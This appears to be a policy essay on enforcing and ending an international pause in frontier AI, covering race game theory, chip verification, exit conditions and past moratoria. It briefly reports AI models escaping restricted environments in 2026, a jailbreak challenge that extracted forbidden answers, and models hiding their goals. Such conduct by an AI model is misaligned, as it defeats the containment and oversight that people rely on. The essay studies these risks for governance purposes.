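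Nobody appears to have measured how much safety research done by AI reduces the danger. Counting experiments would not be enough, because the AI doing them might be untrustworthy. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* raises this problem and points out that an 80 percent chance of being safe may be much easier to reach than strong confidence. Even under very optimistic assumptions, a developer aiming to cut existential risk to 0.25 percent would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the AI were safe as if it were dangerous. More time helps only if researchers know how to get that kind of evidence.

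### Observations that could change people's minds

According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. He hoped that evidence would gradually lead people to agree.

Amodei and Lifland could learn most from testing today's alignment methods on the next generation of models. If the methods keep working with small changes, a year or two of extra time starts to look like enough. If they fail on each new generation, Lifland's estimate of many years looks more realistic. A reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its goals would shorten his estimate even more.

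Belrose argues that safety research needs stronger models. A useful test of this claim is whether researchers studying older models can predict how newer ones will fail. If they can, they would still have plenty to work on during a pause. If the failures keep surprising them, she is right, though building stronger models would also be more dangerous.

Overhang is harder to test. At the growth rates in the example, Anthropic's six-week delay allows a jump of only about 1.4-fold, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between successive models. A year-long halt at a large developer would be much more informative, but no frontier company has tried one.

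## Whether rival countries and companies could be held to a pause

A company that halted frontier training for a year on its own would mostly help its competitors. A pause that bound all of them would solve that problem, but each would then gain by secretly continuing to train. Two American companies share a government that can punish cheating. The United States and China have no authority above them, so an agreement between them would depend on what each believes and can check about the other.

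### Why each country would race

Gan describes the race as a game between two countries, with invented numbers. Each country gets 1 point for surviving, and controlling the most advanced AI is worth another 4. A country that races alone takes all 4, and otherwise the two countries split them. A country loses 0.8 points if it races and 0.2 if it pauses. A catastrophe would wipe out all the gains, and the chance of one is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race.

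A country that races alone can therefore expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 points, while countries that pause together can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 each. The results for the United States and China are as follows, with the American score first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). China faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma: both race and end up with 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

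The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. By the same formulas, a government no longer finds it worthwhile to race alone once it puts the risk of doing so above 34 percent. The next table shows the results with higher perceived risks and everything else unchanged.

| Risk if one country races | Risk if both race | A government's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Race, whatever the rival does |
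| 35% | 45% | Pause only if it is at least 89% sure that the rival will pause |
| 40% | 50% | Pause if it is more than 50% sure that the rival will pause |
| 60% | 70% | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At the intermediate risks, a joint pause and a race are both stable, because neither country gains by breaking a pause and neither wants to be the only one to stop racing. For a pause to hold, each government must believe that racing is very dangerous, that the other government agrees, and that the other expects it to pause. Suppose Washington thinks the risks are 40 and 50 percent, while Beijing thinks they are 20 and 40. Beijing will race, and Washington will race too because it expects this. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore not prevent a race.

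If both governments are already frightened, inspections can help by reassuring each that the other has stopped. Otherwise, inspections have to detect cheating early enough for the other country to respond, so that neither gains by cheating.

The dilemma also depends on how much governments value control of AI compared with survival. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as survival, though Gan says no evidence guides either number. If the two values are swapped, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even at the lowest risks in the table. A government might still choose the original values if it thought living under a rival's superintelligence was hardly better than dying, so much of the race argument depends on how bad people think it would be to lose.

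A government can change the scores for companies directly. Suppose the same numbers describe two American companies, and a law takes 1 point from any company that races. A company that races alone now scores 2.2, and companies that race together score 0, so each does better by pausing. If the government catches only half of the violators, racing alone scores 2.7 on average, and each company is again tempted to race.

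The American government can act quickly against a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all customers, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). But that order applied to products on sale, and officials would find it harder to tell whether a company had stopped a training run.

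### How far ahead the United States is

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. Scher and colleagues put it at six months, and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. These are estimates of how far behind Chinese models are now. If America paused, China might need longer than that to catch up, because it would have less to copy.

A lead of this size gives the United States some room to pause alone. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for twelve months while continuing safety research, close to the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. But pausing alone for that long uses up the leader's whole lead. The model also assumes that the first country to finish developing top-expert AI ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that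 assumption, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

Milder rules can do harm if the rival keeps racing. Gan tested a rule like the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, which makes researchers use older models. The rule raised the global risk from 80 to 87 percent because it slowed the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, which let the follower narrow the gap. A rule that limited research to 5 percent of computing power and reserved 25 percent for safety lowered the risk to 41 percent. The exact percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but supporters of an American waiting period should explain why it would not have the same effect as the lag.

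### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (His administration calls AI in general "SI", for "superintelligence".) He was open to "moderate regulations" agreed with China, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He appears to think the risk of racing is low and the prize is very large.

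Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason to keep developing AI when he said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is a reasonable argument against the United States pausing alone. It is weaker against a joint pause, because unless China cheated, American defenders would face only existing models.

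Chinese reactions to the September essay were suspicious. The Global Times, the state newspaper that accused Amodei of defending American hegemony, also said he wanted to shut China out of the global governance of AI, as Alberto reports. This charge was easy to make because Amodei's plan left coordination with authoritarian countries to the last step.

The Fudan researchers had made a broader argument in June, in response to Anthropic's call for the option of a pause. They said major states treat fast AI progress as a matter of national security and will not choose to restrict themselves. They also thought Anthropic was poorly placed to make the call, since it had reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency with offensive hacking.

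Chinese officials have been more positive about talks between governments. China called its new AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's statement is compatible with a pause but does not commit China to one. The United States does not appear to have proposed a joint pause, so nobody knows how China would respond.

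The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the first exchange on 21 September, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI".

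On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round of their AI talks was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

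By early December, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of major military actions. They had announced no limit on training and no inspections. The incident channel could be useful in a later pause, because a government that suspected cheating would have someone to call before it restarted its own programme. The leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

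### How inspectors would check the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments that distrust each other could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. It assumes that both have the political will to let the agreement work and that a cheater would have a state's resources.

Each country would first declare its AI chips and where it keeps them. Inspectors could check the declarations against manufacturers' records, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But those records may become less useful. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. The more it succeeds, the fewer of its chips will appear in American sales records, and the more inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

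Inspectors then have to find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues also propose using intelligence agencies, electricity records and short-notice inspections.

A chip could also help prove its location. Servers around the world would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

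Inspectors would next visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately, but governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings. The Fudan researchers point out that AI is also moving onto classified military networks. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on such networks. An agreement that exempted military sites would give countries an obvious place to cheat.

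Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a record of its computing jobs, which inspectors would check until the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. This is a demanding standard. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow in any training run.

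Inspectors could check the records in several ways:

- They could repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak secrets.
- They could attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip, to compare the contents of its memory with the declared job.
- They could restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it but only a slow one to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts.

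Finally, whistleblowers can report violations that technical monitoring misses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) models a reward scheme on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer on a secret government project would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

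| Task | Tools available now | Tools that need development |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Company records, factory monitoring | – |
| Locating chips | Intelligence, electricity records, short-notice inspections | Secure location checks built into chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits, chip counts, cameras | – |
| Checking what chips compute | Connection limits, with minor changes to existing equipment | Trusted data centres for repeating jobs; tamper-proof processors |
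| Learning from insiders | Interviews, rewards, asylum | Reliable lie detection |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they studied would take years to develop, but governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. They thought one kind of tamper-proof processor could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. Scher wrote in June 2026 that checking how chips are used still required a lot of research. A pause that began in 2027 would probably have to rely on intrusive visits, which are harder for governments to accept than a device attached to a chip.

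### Why research is harder to check

Scher and colleagues propose that countries restrict research into better AI methods, which would require detecting violations. They cite a study of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher and colleagues know of no method that could reliably find every cluster of chips that small.

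Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, however, so researchers need much more computing power to find out which ones matter. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do this research. Scher guesses that making it a crime would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Even 1 percent could matter if all of that effort went to a single well-funded government project.

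Scher lists 28 measures and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. At known AI companies, Scher would rely mainly on software that reads the company's code and the work its AI models do, and alerts a human only when it finds something suspicious. This would protect trade secrets better than letting inspectors read everything, but inspectors would have to know that the software had checked all the code and that nobody could trick it.

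To deal with research that inspectors fail to find, Scher suggests that they check the training code for new methods whenever anyone trains a model on monitored chips. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on eight hidden chips, but it could not use it in a large monitored data centre without revealing it. This is probably the most practical idea in the paper, because it makes secret research much less useful without requiring anyone to find the researchers. The check would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre.

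AI that can do research on its own will make it harder to check whether a pause is being followed, because a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, not the skilled people who might talk about it today. On the other hand, companies can record everything an AI system does without the legal and moral objections that recording employees would raise. Scher also warns that governments could use these powers to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science.

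### Why a fixed limit on chips would stop working

Suppose inspectors watch every cluster of 10,000 chips or more, because training a dangerous model takes at least that many. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold each year, a cheat will soon be able to train the same model on a smaller cluster. To catch it after t years, inspectors have to watch every cluster of at least

10,000 ÷ 3<sup>t</sup> chips.

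After three years, the number falls to 10,000 ÷ 27, or about 370 chips. The table also shows a slower rate of improvement, which a ban on research might cause.

| Years into the pause | Limit if efficiency triples each year | Limit if it improves 1.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| 1 | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 4,444 |
| 3 | 370 | 2,963 |
| 5 | 41 | 1,317 |

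These figures assume chips of the same quality and training runs of the same length. Faster chips would lower the limit further, and so would a cheat willing to train for longer.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, but if training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10,000 would have to fall to 16 in just under six years. Starting with a strict limit would save governments from negotiating a lower one every year, though it would mean monitoring many universities and small companies long before they could train anything dangerous.

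If governments manage to slow research, a limit on chips lasts much longer, even when some research escapes them.

### Gan's clock

Gan's paper models how long two countries would keep to a pause if each could cheat. It uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month path from automated programming to AI that beats top experts. The pause begins when the leader has automated programming and the other country is six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research. Computing power doubles every six months, while the speed of research doubles every year.

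During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. A follower that cheats at the start needs twelve months to reach the leader's level, but one that waits two years needs less than six. Gan calls this shrinking response time the agreement's clock.

Gan combines this with the game described above. A country that secretly races gets 3.2 points if nobody catches it in time and 1.0 if its rival finds out and restarts. By complying, it gets 2.5. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time is at least

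(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.

Monitoring that would produce an average of m findings a month catches a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. When w shrinks, m must rise to keep that probability the same, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m points. A joint pause is worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

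| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

In this example, the countries stop gaining from a planned three-year pause after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still catch cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The 18.9-month figure changes a great deal under different assumptions.

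| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would comply |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for cheating to work |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
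| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Plan A's pause would last five years, a case Gan does not calculate directly. In the nearest case, a six-year pause with slower AI progress, compliance stops being worthwhile after 19.1 months, or 27.8 months if both countries do the same safety research. On these assumptions, a five-year pause would break down before it was half over. Gan also gives a formula for two equally advanced countries when a year's progress at full speed is decisive. Under that formula, a country would have only about half a month to respond near the end of the fifth year, so monitoring would have to cost about one-twelfth as much as in the example.

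Gan stresses that these dates aren't forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The scores and the cost of monitoring are invented. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the value of a good reputation in later negotiations. Even when a pause would benefit both countries, they might race because each expects the other to.

One of the model's two most important assumptions is that overtaking the paused leader, even briefly, is decisive. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader and still loses. The leader restarts on schedule after three years and reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If finishing first is what matters, that follower has little reason to cheat, and the clock matters much less.

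The clock also runs only because computing power keeps growing. A treaty that froze the supply of chips would stop it in Gan's model, although in reality better methods could have a similar effect to more computing power. Plan A could therefore answer Gan by limiting chip production during the pause, which would also reduce the jump when the pause ended. Chip makers would lose a lot of money, and governments would have to monitor every advanced chip factory.

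Gan also finds that fear can make a pause harder to enforce. In another version of the game, Gan uses the takeoff model's estimate that a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader who believed this would rather stay paused than restart the race after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so it has no reason to fear being caught. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and both countries would then comply until about month 10. A treaty between very frightened governments may therefore need a punishment other than restarting the race, such as trade sanctions.

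### Checking a pause compared with checking other rules

Compute and disclosure rules are much easier to check than a broad international pause, mainly because they don't require a rival's cooperation and can still work despite some cheating.

| Rule | What officials must find out | Whose cooperation they need | What happens if they miss a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure measure | Whether a developer has reported what the law requires, truthfully | Developers under their own law | One danger stays hidden |
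| Training threshold that triggers duties | How much computing a model's training used | Developers that want to sell in their market | One model escapes the duties |
| Export control on chips | Where chips go and who uses them | Chip sellers and friendly governments | A rival gets some extra computing power |
| Worldwide pause | Whether anyone is doing forbidden training or research | Every country with many chips, including rivals | The cheat may take the lead, and others may restart |

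Despite US export controls, Chinese organisations have been able to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad without buying them. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in late 2026, according to TechRadar. The controls could still slow China down while that gap was open, but under a worldwide pause, a gap of that size might be enough for someone to train the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

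Disclosure rules are only partly easy to check, because a regulator can see at once whether a company has published a safety report but not whether the report is true. Scher and Thiergart discuss the related problem of proving that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses. Some existing chips can run a test in a sealed mode that keeps each side's data secret, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this mode would withstand an attack by a powerful state. A domestic regulator needs such technology less because it can demand documents and question employees.

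Some of the work on compute rules would also help enforce a pause. Officials who track chips to prevent smuggling are already building part of the list of chips that inspectors would need. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which are harder for outsiders to count.

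A six-month halt on only the largest training runs would be much easier to check than an indefinite ban that covered research. At a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 10,000 chips would fall only to about 5,800 in six months, and inspectors could concentrate on a few very large data centres. In Gan's example, the follower would still need more than ten months to catch up if it cheated at the end of the six months.

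## How a pause would end, and how earlier moratoria ended

Besides being easier to check, a six-month halt has a known end date. Most proposals since 2023 don't have one. Some would keep a pause in place until scientists agree that AI is safe, and others until an agency or a group of governments lifts it. Finke notes that some people see the lack of agreement about how a pause would end as an obstacle to any treaty. That makes sense, because a government is unlikely to give up frontier AI without knowing how it could get it back.

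### A date, a finding or a vote

A fixed date suits governments that distrust each other, since none of them has to rely on anyone's judgement about when to end the pause. But if companies are confident that a five-year halt will end on schedule, they can buy chips and prepare training runs in the final year, which makes the jump at the end larger. Finke thinks governments might have to tighten the restrictions to make up for this, and tighter restrictions are harder to enforce. The date may also come too early or too late for safety research, as with the twenty years in *A Narrow Path*.

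A halt that ends when a condition is found to be met, such as proof that alignment methods work, is tied to its purpose. Companies that want to restart have a reason to pay for the research needed to meet the condition, but also a reason to meet its wording without achieving its purpose. Because nobody knows when the restart will come, keeping a huge stock of idle chips is risky, so the jump may be smaller. Governments have to trust whoever decides that the condition has been met. The Chinese government would worry that a panel might find it met just when American companies were ready to restart. The halt would also be permanent if nobody could ever meet the condition.

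Having governments vote periodically on whether to continue a pause lets them respond to events that nobody foresaw when they wrote the treaty. Each vote is also a chance for a partner to leave, so every country will want to keep its laboratories ready to restart. How long the pause lasts depends heavily on what happens when the governments disagree. Suppose the United States and China vote every year, and each has an 80 percent chance of wanting to continue, whatever the other wants.

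| Rule | Chance of surviving one vote | Chance of surviving five votes |
|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses unless both vote to renew it | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 11% |
| The halt continues unless both vote to lift it | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% | 82% |

The numbers are invented, and real governments influence each other. But the two governments hold the same opinions in both rows, so the default alone explains why one halt will probably collapse and the other will probably last. A right to withdraw removes most of the difference, because either country can then leave a halt that it could not vote down.

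### Finke's seven exit conditions

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how a pause would end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a cap on training compute, and that a few weaker countries have not joined. Governments would raise the cap in steps as certain conditions were met, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement.

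The right condition for ending a pause depends on what the agreement is for, which its members may disagree about. If they mainly fear AI that escapes control, they might wait for a capable model whose behaviour researchers can fully explain or mathematically prove safe. If they fear misuse, they might wait for a model that determined testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. If they fear mass unemployment, they might require each government to submit a plan for dealing with it. If they fear the race itself, they might wait until a single international project has replaced the competing companies.

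Finke grades seven kinds of condition on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom a country keeps and how well similar conditions have worked.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
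|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

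None of the seven scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The grade for an absence of incidents also seems too high, because a halt should itself reduce incidents. A few quiet years under the cap would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen without it. Finke makes a similar point and adds that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

Even a treaty with no exit clause can end. Under the general law of treaties, all the members can agree to end it, and a member can sometimes leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely case of such a change would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

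Finke recommends combining a time limit with conditions. The restrictions would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for easing them. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

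Finke's proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added restrictions two years later. Finke reverses the order and puts restrictions first, because AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted while governments study it.

This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about exits before the halt has begun, but its default is the weaker of the two in the table of votes. A country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that approval from only some members might be enough, though an agreement that overruled the United States or China would probably lose that country's participation.

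Scher and colleagues would rather a halt be too long than too short. They accept that five years might reduce the danger substantially, but think it might not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten if the work went well.

### Why "broad scientific consensus" is hard to test

The Statement on Superintelligence would end its prohibition only with "broad scientific consensus" on safety, and Scher and colleagues also mention an established consensus. An official applying either phrase would need to know which scientists count, what to ask them and how many must agree. If 90 out of 100 experts had to agree, eleven sceptics could prolong the halt indefinitely, but if 51 were enough, development could resume while 49 thought it would kill everyone. The choice of experts might also decide the result, since many of those who know most about frontier AI work for companies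 that want to build it.

Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the estimates, because one may care more about unemployment than the council does and another may be willing to take bigger risks.

The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge proposed solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. This is more promising, but a specific test can be passed too easily. Finke cites an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. They often got some answers, but nobody got all ten. That result would have misled any government that relied on it, because several people got all ten answers within five days in a later open challenge.

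A more basic difficulty is that the experts would have to agree about systems that no one would be allowed to build. Scher and colleagues want alignment researchers to have "a years-long track record" of success. During the halt, researchers could earn that record only on models below the cap, and Amodei and his critics dispute whether methods that work on those models would also work on a superintelligence. Raising the cap gradually would help, because researchers could predict how the next model would behave and then check, but each check would require someone to build a more dangerous model.

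### What ended four earlier moratoria

Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified a finding that would end the agreement. Moratoria on particular kinds of research or testing are a better place to look for such a condition.

| Moratorium | What stopped | Whom it bound | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
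| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Biologists everywhere, voluntarily | Seven months | A conference that agreed on precautions |
| Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | Nuclear test explosions | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, without a treaty | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US funding for work likely to make certain viruses more dangerous | Researchers with US government money | Three years and two months | A new review procedure |
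| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | The creation of cloned babies | Scientists in many countries, under different rules | Still in place | Nothing so far |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy. Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere had complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The riskiest experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

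The participants at Asilomar needed only to agree on ways to contain a mistake, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had shown that the experiments themselves were safe. Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for a short AI pause, but AI has no good equivalent of the weakened bacteria. Developers rely on restricted computer environments, and their models got out of several of those in 2026.

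The biologists also had less to lose. They were a fairly small group who depended on public grants, and Genentech, the company that did most to commercialize gene splicing, was founded only in 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same point about Asilomar, that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back".

The stakes in the halt to nuclear testing were closer to those of AI. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 1958 while diplomats negotiated a treaty, and the three nuclear powers had all stopped by early November. At the end of 1959 he said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The halt then continued without an end date, a treaty or inspections. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961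 the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever, so it must have been preparing during the halt. The United States began testing underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

After the earlier halt in nuclear testing ended, President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". Yet in 1963 the same three countries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Each country could check whether the others were complying, and the ban lasted, unlike the earlier halt.

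The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that arms control is a good model for writing AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. This is too pessimistic about large training runs, since inspectors can find and count chips, but it is right about research, which doesn't produce the seismic waves or fallout that reveal a nuclear test. A pause would also have to bind private companies that compete for customers, a pressure that the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing did not face.

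### Virus research and cloning

In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents with other dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Officials also told researchers on about twenty existing projects to stop, but later let several of the projects continue.

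That pause was to last until the government had a policy for such work. An advisory board met, consultants wrote a long study of the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 the government adopted a procedure for reviewing each proposal before funding it. Scientists still disagreed about whether the work was worth the danger. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt in funding.

The pause in virus research is the best precedent for the Sanders–Casar pause, which would also end when an agency had its rules and a review process in place. It suggests that such a pause could last years and might end with the main dispute unresolved. But the government could stop the virus research by withholding its own funding. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so Congress would have to ban the work itself.

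The halt on human cloning is the only one of the four that became lasting. In March 1997, days after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. A national commission then recommended a legal ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Congress never passed a ban. Many other countries adopted bans with no end date, and nobody has produced good evidence that a cloned child has been born.

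The United States has gone nearly thirty years without cloned babies, even though no federal law forbids them. Technical difficulty is part of the reason. Dolly was the only success among 277 cloned embryos, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Probably more important, hardly anyone wants a cloned child, there are other ways to have children, and a scientist who tried to clone one would be disgraced. By contrast, frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users, and its developers are admired and rich.

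Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, argued in his 2022 essay *Paths Untaken* that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, partly because they forget the technologies that were never built. In a 2019 study of nuclear weapons, he found that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. His work is good evidence that restraint happens, but it is less useful for judging whether a halt in frontier AI would last, because few of the technologies that people gave up were already earning as much money as frontier AI.

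### Halts that never end, and halts that end too soon

Many opponents of a pause fear that it would become permanent. An official who lifts a pause will be blamed if something goes wrong, but is unlikely to be blamed for a cure that the pause kept from being discovered. Companies that already sell models above the cap might come to favor keeping it, as might the agency that enforces it. AI Impacts, in its search for examples of overhang, noted that governments seldom lift bans completely.

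Supporters have the opposite fear, that the halt would lapse before anyone had solved the problem. The four moratoria give them more reason to worry. The nuclear moratorium, which required the great powers to give up a military advantage, collapsed. Frontier AI is much closer to that case than to the moratorium that has lasted, which required almost no sacrifice from anyone. Four well-known cases are not much evidence, but OpenAI's restarts in 2026 also support the fear, since it resumed one large run in August and had to stop again within a month.

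The fear that a pause would become permanent is more reasonable when the pause is a national law with no end date. Congress struggles to pass laws, and lifting the pause would take another one unless the first included a way to end it. The Sanders–Casar pause would continue indefinitely if the new agency never finished its rules. An international agreement that any member can leave is much more likely to end too soon.

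The two mistakes also differ in how easily people could correct them. A later government can lift a halt that has gone on too long, though it cannot bring back people whom better medicine would have saved. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to correct a halt that ended too early. This favours erring on the long side, unless the halt needs such strict surveillance that later governments are no longer free to end it.

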